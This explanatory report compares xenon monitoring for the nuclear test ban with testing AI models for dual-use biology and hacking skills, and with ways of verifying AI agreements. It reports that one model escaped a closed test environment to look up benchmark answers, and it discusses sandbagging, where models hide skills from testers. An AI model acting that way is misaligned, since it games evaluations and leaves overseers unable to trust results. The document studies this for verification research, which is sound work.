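The first detector went into the Fleurus plant. ANSTO installed the second in Sydney in October 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Isotope producers in atmospheric monitoring initiative* (2019). By 2023 the project's listed participants also included Argentina's atomic energy commission, the Hartlepool power station in England, and the American companies Niowave and SHINE. Chile's nuclear energy commission joined that December, according to NNSA's *U.S. and Chile work together to enhance nuclear explosion monitoring* (2023).

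The STAX project originally planned to install up to 18 systems in five years. In September 2025, the project's seventh year, Metz, Friese and Bowyer reported in *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* that six facilities had equipment and work at a seventh was in progress. The programme of the CTBTO's conference that month included a talk on installing a STAX monitor at the La Reina research reactor in Santiago. Some other facilities share data from equipment they already had. The project planned to keep its detectors running and was looking for more facilities to volunteer.

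The detectors cover fewer of the strongest sources than one would expect from their number. Of the sites named in 2023, only those in Belgium, Australia and Argentina were long-established producers of molybdenum-99, and one of the others was a power station. The list did not include Pelindaba or any plant in Russia, China or Pakistan. Some of these plants may be harder to recruit because an American laboratory controls the project, which is one reason to move the data to the CTBTO eventually.

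Most of the practical problems that Metz and colleagues report were ordinary ones:

- In rooms without temperature control, the detectors' electric chillers could draw unusually high current.
- In dirty surroundings, filters could clog and make a detector overheat, so operators need to clean them at least once a week.
- Nearby electrical panels may have blurred the spectra at one or more sites.
- Computers, backup batteries and some of the electronics failed and needed replacing.
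- Windows updates stopped the automatic transfer of data until someone restarted the software.
- The database's firewall rejected files from internet addresses it did not recognize.

These problems show that a chimney detector needs money and attention for as long as the plant operates, but they don't cast doubt on the method. A software update could cause a gap in the very data that analysts need to explain a xenon detection.

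Lowering emissions can do more than even perfect reporting. Bowyer notes that subtracting a plant's contribution always leaves some uncertainty, because the station's measurement has random error. In the earlier SAUNA II example, 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 produced 85 counts. A plant's plume of 20 mBq/m³ would produce about 1,700. Chance alone would make that number vary by about 41, equivalent to 0.5 mBq/m³, which is roughly five times what the station could detect in clean air. Analysts could therefore miss a faint plume from a test even if they knew the plant's release and the wind exactly. Errors in the weather model usually add much more uncertainty.

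### Why a producer would bother

A plant that already meets its health and safety limits gains little from cutting its xenon emissions further. At the 2015 workshop, Emmy Hoffmann of ANSTO said of the emissions that "there is no driver to reduce apart from the impact on IMS stations". The plant pays for the equipment, but the benefit goes to every country that relies on the monitoring network, and competitors that install nothing have lower costs. Doll and colleagues find producers sympathetic but say that cost has limited the equipment producers have installed.

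Yudiutomo Imardjoko, who headed the Indonesian company, said in 2015 that three years of cooperation had not been very expensive. But the company's plant was small, and much of the cooperation consisted of measuring emissions, with a chimney monitor that the CTBTO and the United States had helped to install. A large plant that needed a new building full of charcoal would have to spend more.

Producers can benefit too. The pilot study at Fleurus notes that xenon can hide releases of isotopes that matter more for health, so emitting less xenon would make a plant safer. Cooperation can also help a producer's reputation, and several companies have publicized their pledges.

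Any requirement has to leave the medical supply intact. A long shutdown to fit new equipment could delay scans. Other plants might make up the shortfall, as some apparently did when Chalk River stopped, but they would then release more xenon. Holding the gas longer does not reduce how much molybdenum a plant can sell, so it is easier to accept than limits on production.

The incentives are better for new plants, where cold charcoal beds would add a few hundred thousand dollars to the construction cost. Their designers could also leave room for a chimney detector. Among existing plants, reducing emissions at Pelindaba would matter most. If the estimates are right, halving its releases would remove 9 to 18 times as much xenon-133 as closing the Australian plant, but the present system is voluntary and doesn't require Pelindaba's operator to make any reduction.

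## Permitted and prohibited AI capability that score alike in tests

Testers of AI models face much the same problem as an analyst with a xenon sample. A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do, may show that a model is very good at solving problems in a virus laboratory or at breaking into software. Vaccine researchers and security engineers need the same skills, which specialists call dual-use capabilities, so a high score doesn't show whether the model will do more good or harm. The AI problem may well be harder, because gas from an isotope plant and gas from a bomb come from different processes and often differ slightly, whereas a model can give the same answer to two people when only one of them means harm.

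### Treaties, laws and company thresholds

No international agreement yet prohibits any AI capability. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons regardless of the tools used to make them, but it does not limit what an AI model can do.

The closest thing to an agreement on AI capability is the "super intelligence" accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) adds that it covers risks in computer security, biology and chemistry but does not legally bind the signatories. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some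 American policymakers want a similar accord with China, but Mahmood reports that they first want to extend the American lead in AI to as much as two years.

Talks on AI weapons have not produced a prohibition either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on such rules on 21 November 2026. The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. Two months earlier, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI.

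Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software but only restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The draft therefore treats the first ability as harmful in itself and the second as dual-use. But it covers only exports, not what developers may build, and a single model may have both abilities.

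The most developed thresholds are in company safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. For example, the framework Anthropic used in 2025 required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. No test of the model alone can directly measure this effect on a person, so the company has to infer it from test scores and experiments.

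### How an evaluation produces a score

Most biology tests for AI consist of questions whose answers experts have settled in advance. For the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists wrote 279 questions about practical laboratory problems. In the format used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test taker must pick out all the true ones. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct selection.

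This is a strict way to mark. If each question had *n* statements and a test taker judged each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

score = *p*ⁿ

Someone guessing would judge all four statements correctly 1 time in 16, and all ten correctly about 1 time in 1,000. With six statements, someone who judged 78% of them correctly would score 23%, about what experts score on this test. A model that judged 90% correctly would score 53%. A fairly modest improvement in knowledge can therefore double the score.

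The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model's test results, explains that the Virology Capabilities Test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, though it covers methods of potential dual-use relevance. The exclusion is sensible, since questions about making weapons would themselves be hazardous, but the score then measures a related skill, and the tester has to guess how well that skill transfers to the excluded material. The developer used only the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%.

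A second test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, comes somewhat closer. Biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons, and the questions cover topics such as isolating viruses, altering their genes and finding out why an experiment failed. A laboratory developing a vaccine against one of these pathogens would need much the same help.

Scores can also be wrong for simpler reasons. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A few of Zhang and colleagues' human participants also found questions from two public tests online.

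### What AI adds for a beginner

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model helps a person, which specialists call uplift. They gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use only the internet, while the others could also use several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table shows the average scores on four of the eight tests.

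| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

Across all the tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is always larger than the ratio of the percentages when accuracy rises. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, so comparing the two groups requires some care.

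The last row is an exception. Both groups received the published paper describing the method for that task, and the advantage from AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information. If so, much of the models' help on the other tests may have been in finding the right information. However, a mistake in the task's instructions makes its result less certain.

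All of this work was done on computers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a similar comparison in a laboratory in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use models from the same three companies, without the programs that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

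The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

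This effect is much smaller than on the screen tests, although the models were of the same generation. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often could not recognize a wrong answer, and the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements.

But the trial does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old now, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst case.

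Even a perfect trial of this kind would not solve the dual-use problem, because it measures how much help a person gets, whatever they want it for. Participants tried to make a harmless virus that carries a gene for a green protein, and researchers use the same type of virus to deliver gene therapy. If a better model raised the completion rate from 5% to 50%, that would be good news for training laboratory staff but also worrying evidence about weapons, because many of the same steps apply.

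### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers have sometimes acted before they had a clear answer. Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model crossed the threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own trials with novices, which showed notable uplift in plans for acquiring biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies had perhaps only 8 to 10 participants.

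OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies started from the dangerous explanation and would have dropped it only with good evidence against it, whereas a xenon analyst starts from the ordinary explanation. The companies' approach makes sense when a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm causes some inconvenience. But that inconvenience falls mainly on biologists with legitimate questions, and it grows as models improve, because danger is harder to rule out in a stronger model. After a few years, nearly every leading model may qualify for the stricter safeguards, and the threshold will then be of little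 use for identifying the more dangerous ones.

### Finding flaws in software

Computer security has the same problem in a purer form, because the work takes place entirely on computers and a test can come very close to real work. An attacker must find a flaw in a program, then write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Defenders also look for flaws, so that they can repair them, and they often write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair works.

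In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to the news site The Decoder.

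The two groups of models differed even more at the last step. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models averaged 20. Yet when Moonshot released Kimi K3, The Decoder noted that it came close to the leading Western models on popular general benchmarks. Models with similar general ability can therefore differ considerably in their skill at writing exploits.

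The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets these models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. An attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, the weaker model, than from a stronger one that refuses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the hacking material

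Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a rare direct test of whether a developer can remove a model's hacking skill and keep its other abilities. Released in October 2026, it is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or modify it. Its ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

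Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In each task of its in-house test, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's protections switched on. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. Constantin gives these results:

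| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the increase in hacking skill came with the rest of the training.

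There is a more favourable way to read the numbers. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also makes the gap look smaller, because a model that often fails at first can still succeed later. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the score would be

score = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. Scores of 90.5% and 81% would then correspond to about 54% and 43% per attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but an attacker who can try as often as he likes would notice the difference less than the single-attempt figures suggest.

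The cuts also put the released model below DeepSeek's instead of above it, which matters because Moonshot's standard is to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company also considers the model weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because the standard is relative, it could have ruled out a much weaker model a year earlier, and it will permit a stronger one as soon as competitors improve. It limits how much any one release adds to what attackers already have, but it doesn't limit the total capability available to them.

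So much hacking skill may have survived because exploiting a flaw is mostly good programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program behaves in unusual conditions and keep trying after failures, and repairing the flaw takes the same abilities. The cuts may also have come too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which already solved a third of the tasks, so it probably inherited some hacking knowledge from earlier training. A third possibility is that the filter missed relevant material. The published scores fit all three explanations, and only the first would mean that hacking skill is inseparable from general skill.

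Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability was a by-product of training on broad programming data. This is slightly overstated, since the security tasks in reinforcement learning were presumably meant to teach security skills. The 81% that remained after Moonshot removed those tasks is better evidence for Maier's point.

### Can a narrower test tell them apart?

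Broad scores hide differences in ability, which is the argument for narrower tests. Kimi K3 looked like a leading model on general benchmarks but completed none of the 41 exploits. In biology, novices with AI outscored experts on dangerous pathogens but not on molecular biology in general. If performance varies this much between related skills, testers should be able to find tasks that matter far more to an attacker than to anyone else. A model that did unusually well on those tasks would deserve suspicion, much as an unusual isotope ratio does.

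Computer security seems to offer such tasks. A programmer repairing a flaw must find and understand it, but seldom needs an exploit that gets past every protection. Even fewer people need to take over one machine after another in a network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* separates bounded technical tasks from multi-stage attacks and from open-ended research on real targets. The Chinese export draft makes a similar distinction between generating malicious software and discovering flaws. On this view, Moonshot's result is encouraging, because a first attempt at filtering lowered the model's hacking score while it still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general programming test, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

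Those who think that only use, access and intent can separate permitted from prohibited capability would answer that every one of these tasks has a lawful user. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks by the same methods as criminals, right up to taking over the last machine. Irregular found Kimi K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack, which is what these testers are paid to do. Their work is legal because the network's owner agreed to it, but the code doesn't show that agreement. Likewise, a student making a gene therapy virus and a terrorist practising for something worse could ask a model the same questions for weeks. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

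This view also explains why equally capable models can pose different risks. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, watch their requests for suspicious patterns and cut off their access. It can do this without deciding whether the capability is good or bad in itself.

In practice, such controls have been unreliable. Among Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Users can also easily lie about their intent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do little to restrict access, monitor use or improve the safeguards, as AsiaOne points out. Users can also train the model further on the kind of material that the developer removed. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before anyone has used it, based only on tests.

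The argument for judging by use and access is the stronger one for models that a company hosts, because evidence about a customer can settle cases that test scores can't. Open-weight models need narrower tests, even if those tests separate the two uses badly. Developers could measure how badly. Moonshot's comparison shows how the cuts affected attacks, but Maier reports no equivalent figures for defence. If both versions were also tested on finding and repairing flaws, and the filtered one did just as well, that would be good evidence that at least part of the harmful skill can be removed without reducing defensive skill. If its score fell as much as its attack score did, the cuts would have hindered defenders as much as attackers.

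## Which xenon monitoring methods carry over to AI testing

If states prohibited an AI capability, an inspectorate would have to test each model, pick out unusual results, look for innocent explanations and report to governments, roughly as xenon analysts do with air samples. The statistical methods of xenon monitoring would transfer well, but the methods for explaining a result would not, because they rely on physics that has no equivalent in a model's test scores.

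| Step in xenon monitoring | Counterpart in AI testing | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | A score too high to be chance | Yes |
| Abnormal threshold from the past year | A score unusual among the past year's models | Not as a legal limit |
| Isotope ratios | A profile of scores across several tests | Only as a hint |
| Stack data | The developer's own records | Only if others can check them |
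| Second laboratory | A second team of testers | Yes, if it uses a different kind of test |
| Judgement by states | Judgement by states | Yes, but few could check the evidence |

### What AI proposals take from the test ban

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements already cite test-ban monitoring. An early one, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type it reviewed, including the IMS, though some failures may be unknown because a small, well-sealed test might leave no trace. Its lessons mostly concern checks on AI chips, but one example rule, of the kind considered here, would stop the training of a large model once its hacking ability reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

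In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, the policy researcher Tim Fist cites the seismic network as a technology that made an agreement possible. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on climate engineering, also credits the IMS with making its own measurements and sharing them with every signatory, whereas most agreements check what states report about themselves.

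*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) borrows the most from the test ban's verification system. It proposes a new AI organization that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, much as the CTBTO monitors the air and ground, and send inspectors when something looked abnormal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends joint technical tests before governments fix their positions. The model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's verification system, though AI would need much shorter cycles.

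These proposals draw on the test ban's network, institutions and diplomacy, not on its xenon analysis. So where this section compares individual xenon methods with tests of AI models, it goes beyond the proposals, except where a source is named.

### A decision threshold for scores

The decision threshold is the easiest step to transfer. A model's score varies by chance with the choice of questions, just as a detector's count varies with the timing of decays. If *p* is the reference score and *n* the number of questions, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate is

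threshold = *p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. If testers treat that figure as exact, a model would have to score about 27.6% before they could conclude that it was better than the experts. It would need a true success rate of about 35% to reach that score 19 times out of 20. Four times as many questions would halve the required margin over the experts' score.

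Testers have an advantage over xenon analysts because a model, unlike a xenon sample, does not decay. They can repeat a test as often as their resources allow, and several laboratories can work on identical copies.

Choosing the reference score is harder. Clean air contains no radioxenon, so a xenon analyst can use zero as the reference. For a virology test, the reference could be random guessing, a beginner with internet access or an expert, and each gives a different threshold. Exceeding any of these thresholds would still not settle the dual-use question.

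### Why a yearly baseline would drift

An inspectorate could compare each model's results with those from the past year, as the IDC does with xenon readings. But as models improved, the inspectorate would come to treat a prohibited level as typical.

Suppose an agreement prohibits models that score 60% or more on a hacking test. The table applies the IDC's formula, the median plus three times the difference between the quartiles, to invented scores for two years, with every score 20 points higher in the second year.

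| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 15% | 35% |
| Median | 20% | 40% |
| Upper quartile | 25% | 45% |
| Abnormal threshold | 20 + 3 × 10 = 50% | 40 + 3 × 10 = 70% |
| A model that scores 60% | Unusual | Typical |

Real scores can rise faster than this. On Moonshot's in-house hacking test, Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three months after the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3. These results come from one company's test, but a score of 60% would look low among models like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

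The formula can also set a threshold above 100%, which no model could reach. For example, if the median were 50% and the quartiles 30% and 70%, the threshold would be 170%. Using the odds of success instead of a percentage would remove the 100% ceiling, but the threshold would still drift.

A station's xenon threshold drifts too, such as when a new isotope plant opens. This does less harm because the threshold only helps analysts decide which samples to examine first, and a nuclear test remains prohibited however much xenon the plants release. If an AI agreement used this kind of threshold as its legal limit, the limit would loosen whenever developers as a group exceeded it.

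A prohibition therefore needs a fixed limit, but that limit has to be reviewed and sometimes revised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its inspectorate evaluate declared models and use the results to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need revising. According to the draft, new prompting methods could also greatly raise an old model's score on a critical test. A model could therefore be under the limit when first tested and over it months later, without any change to the model itself.

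Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Daley considers training compute sensible to monitor for now, because a large training run is hard to hide. But more efficient training can produce a more capable model within the same limit, and some models gain new abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer.

An inspectorate could help keep the limit stable by storing a few old models as references and running them on every new version of its test, much as a xenon station checks its energy scale against caesium-137. If the old models' scores rose, the testing method must have changed. If only new models scored higher, the models had probably improved. The stored models would also help the inspectorate convert the limit from the old test to the new one when scores approached 100% and it had to write harder questions.

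A moving baseline would still help inspectors decide what to examine. If a developer's new model did far better than its earlier ones with about the same declared computing power, inspectors would have reason to ask about undeclared training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, but leave calibrating those triggers to later work. They also say AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a one-year record could be out of date before it was complete.

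### Score profiles and power signatures

When analysts cannot identify the source of xenon from its amount, they use isotope ratios. The counterpart in AI testing would be to compare a model's scores on different skills, such as writing exploits and repairing code.

Such a profile would be much weaker evidence than an isotope ratio. Fission yields and half-lives are the same in every country, and a bomb's designer cannot change how fast xenon-135 decays. No similar law fixes the relation between a model's scores, so a developer can change the profile deliberately, as Moonshot did by filtering its training data. A dangerous model could also have an ordinary profile if all its scores were high.

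Arms inspectors have distinguished similar-looking weapons before, when they could find a physical difference. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a different warhead configuration, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years to check what left it. The paper argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance.

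AI has physical signatures, but they come from the computing rather than the finished model. About once a second during training, the chips calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Power use has no such regular pattern during inference, when the model answers users' questions.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update, the step in which training changes the model's weights, was especially easy to recognize.

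An inspectorate would more likely have a slower meter on the supply to a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They used a sonar method that tracks a drifting tone, because the rhythm of a real training run changes as chips slow down or overheat. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

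That rate applies to each five-minute window, so a data centre that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated each of the day's 288 windows separately. They would therefore have to judge longer periods as a whole. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Other computing with a similar cycle sets it off too, much as xenon from isotope plants can be mistaken for xenon from a nuclear test. Kimpson and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated power data and Gargiulo and Kulp's comes from one chip, so both methods still need trials in working data centres.

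Even a perfect power signature would show only that training took place. It could support a ban on large undeclared training runs, but it couldn't distinguish a model trained to design vaccines from one trained to design pathogens.

### Developers' records in place of stack data

Xenon analysts can use stack data to estimate how much of a reading came from a known plant and subtract that amount. A developer's records of its training data, computing use and test results could similarly help explain a high score. Inspectors might be less worried, for example, if the records showed that a model had learned virology from ordinary textbooks and papers than if they showed it had trained on thousands of examples of weapons work.

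Contributions to a xenon reading add up, so analysts can subtract the part that comes from medical isotope plants. Inspectors could not do the same with an AI model's hacking score. A score of 80% does not divide into 60 points from lawful programming and 20 from something else, because a model can learn the same skill from both.

Records are also easier to trust when someone else can check them. If a plant reported no release on a day when xenon-133 from its direction reached three stations, analysts would know something was wrong. For AI, the closest independent checks are chip inventories and power use. Daley describes an agreement in which laboratories and cloud companies keep tamper-evident records of large training runs, and a joint secretariat compares those records with chip inventories.

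Computing records would reveal far more than a chimney detector does. According to Daley, they could show how quickly a state can mobilize its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Better analysis software increases this risk, because the same software that finds a violation can extract secrets from harmless data. A state may respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

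Modest records also look more politically feasible. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. They conclude that reporting duties could transfer to AI, but that deep access to systems or training data would be much harder to introduce and justify. Records from such access would be the most informative about what a model can do.

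Technical methods may narrow this gap. Fist suggests that a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its computing log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents but would match only that version, so the developer could not rewrite the log later without being detected. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on data that each kept private. Neither method would show that the original log was complete.

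### False alarms and a second test

Prohibited models would presumably be rare, so even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an inspectorate tests 200 models, of which 2 are prohibited. Its test catches 90% of prohibited models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it will flag 1.8 prohibited models and 19.8 permitted ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be right.

The same result follows from the odds. Before testing, the odds that a given model is prohibited are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.10, or 9, which raises them to 1 to 11. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 9 to 11, which is a probability of 45%.

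| Rule for flagging a model | Prohibited models flagged | Permitted models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 1.62 | 1.98 | 45% |
| Both tests, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 1.62 | 9.9 | 14% |
| Either test, independent errors | 1.98 | 37.6 | 5% |

Requiring both tests to flag a model removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the share of prohibited models caught falls from 90% to 81%. Accepting a flag from either test catches 99% of them but nearly doubles the false alarms. An inspectorate could run the second test only on the 22 or so models that the first one flagged, much as the CTBTO sends only some samples to its laboratories.

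The third row is probably closer to a second laboratory repeating the first one's test. In xenon work, a second measurement can correct errors in the first, but it does not show whether the gas came from a bomb. Likewise, if a permitted model scores high because it knows a lot of virology, a second team with the same questions will get the same score.

A useful second test would therefore collect a different kind of evidence. One option is a laboratory trial with beginners. But Hong and colleagues' trial lasted eight weeks and involved 153 participants, so repeating it for 22 flagged models would be a huge undertaking.

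Institutions for joint testing are beginning to appear. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute, together with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. It argues that a country without leading AI companies is a more trustworthy verifier, because it has no laboratory to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. The article acknowledges that Australia is an American ally, so China might not accept its results.

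The 90% and 10% in the example are assumptions, and an inspectorate would struggle to measure the real figures. Xenon researchers could check their methods against 102 recorded releases from Nevada tests, but nobody has a similar collection of AI models known to be prohibited. Confirming a 90% detection rate to within about 10 points would take roughly 35 such models, and building them for testing would create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

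An agreement could avoid this by defining a prohibited model as one that scores above a certain level on a test. This would prevent most disputes about false alarms, but the rule would cover only what the test measures, and developers would have a strong reason to train their models to score just below the limit.

### Lasting capabilities and models that hold back

AI testers have one advantage because a capability, unlike an explosion, is a lasting property. They can examine a model again years later with better methods, whereas xenon from a nuclear test soon decays.

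The difference matters more after a detection. A nuclear test is itself the violation, so evidence of it is still useful 55 days later, as it was in 2013. A prohibited model can do harm for as long as someone has a copy. Daley notes that if monitors find a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model, the discovery still provides information but comes too late to be a warning.

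Test-ban monitoring therefore fits rules about training better than rules about capability. A training run, like an explosion, happens at a particular place and time and leaves physical traces. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after about five years of serious work. They consider every verification tool imperfect and recommend combining several. They list sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems in model evaluation.

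An AI model might recognize a test and perform below its ability, or its developer might have trained it to fail certain questions. Xenon monitoring doesn't have this problem, because xenon atoms decay at the same rate whether or not a detector is nearby. According to a United Nations science brief (2025), many properties of the most advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers.

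Repeating the test may not help, because a model that hides a skill in one laboratory may also hide it in the next. If one of the two prohibited models in the example always hid its skill, similar tests would catch at most one of the two, however many were run. A high score would still be good evidence that a model has a skill, once testers had ruled out leaked answers, but a low score would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, just as an absence of xenon does not rule out a nuclear test.

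Close access can reduce the risk of deception. The draft treaty would have its own officials run evaluations, either at the inspectorate's facilities or on monitored computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of work and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used.

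### Who decides

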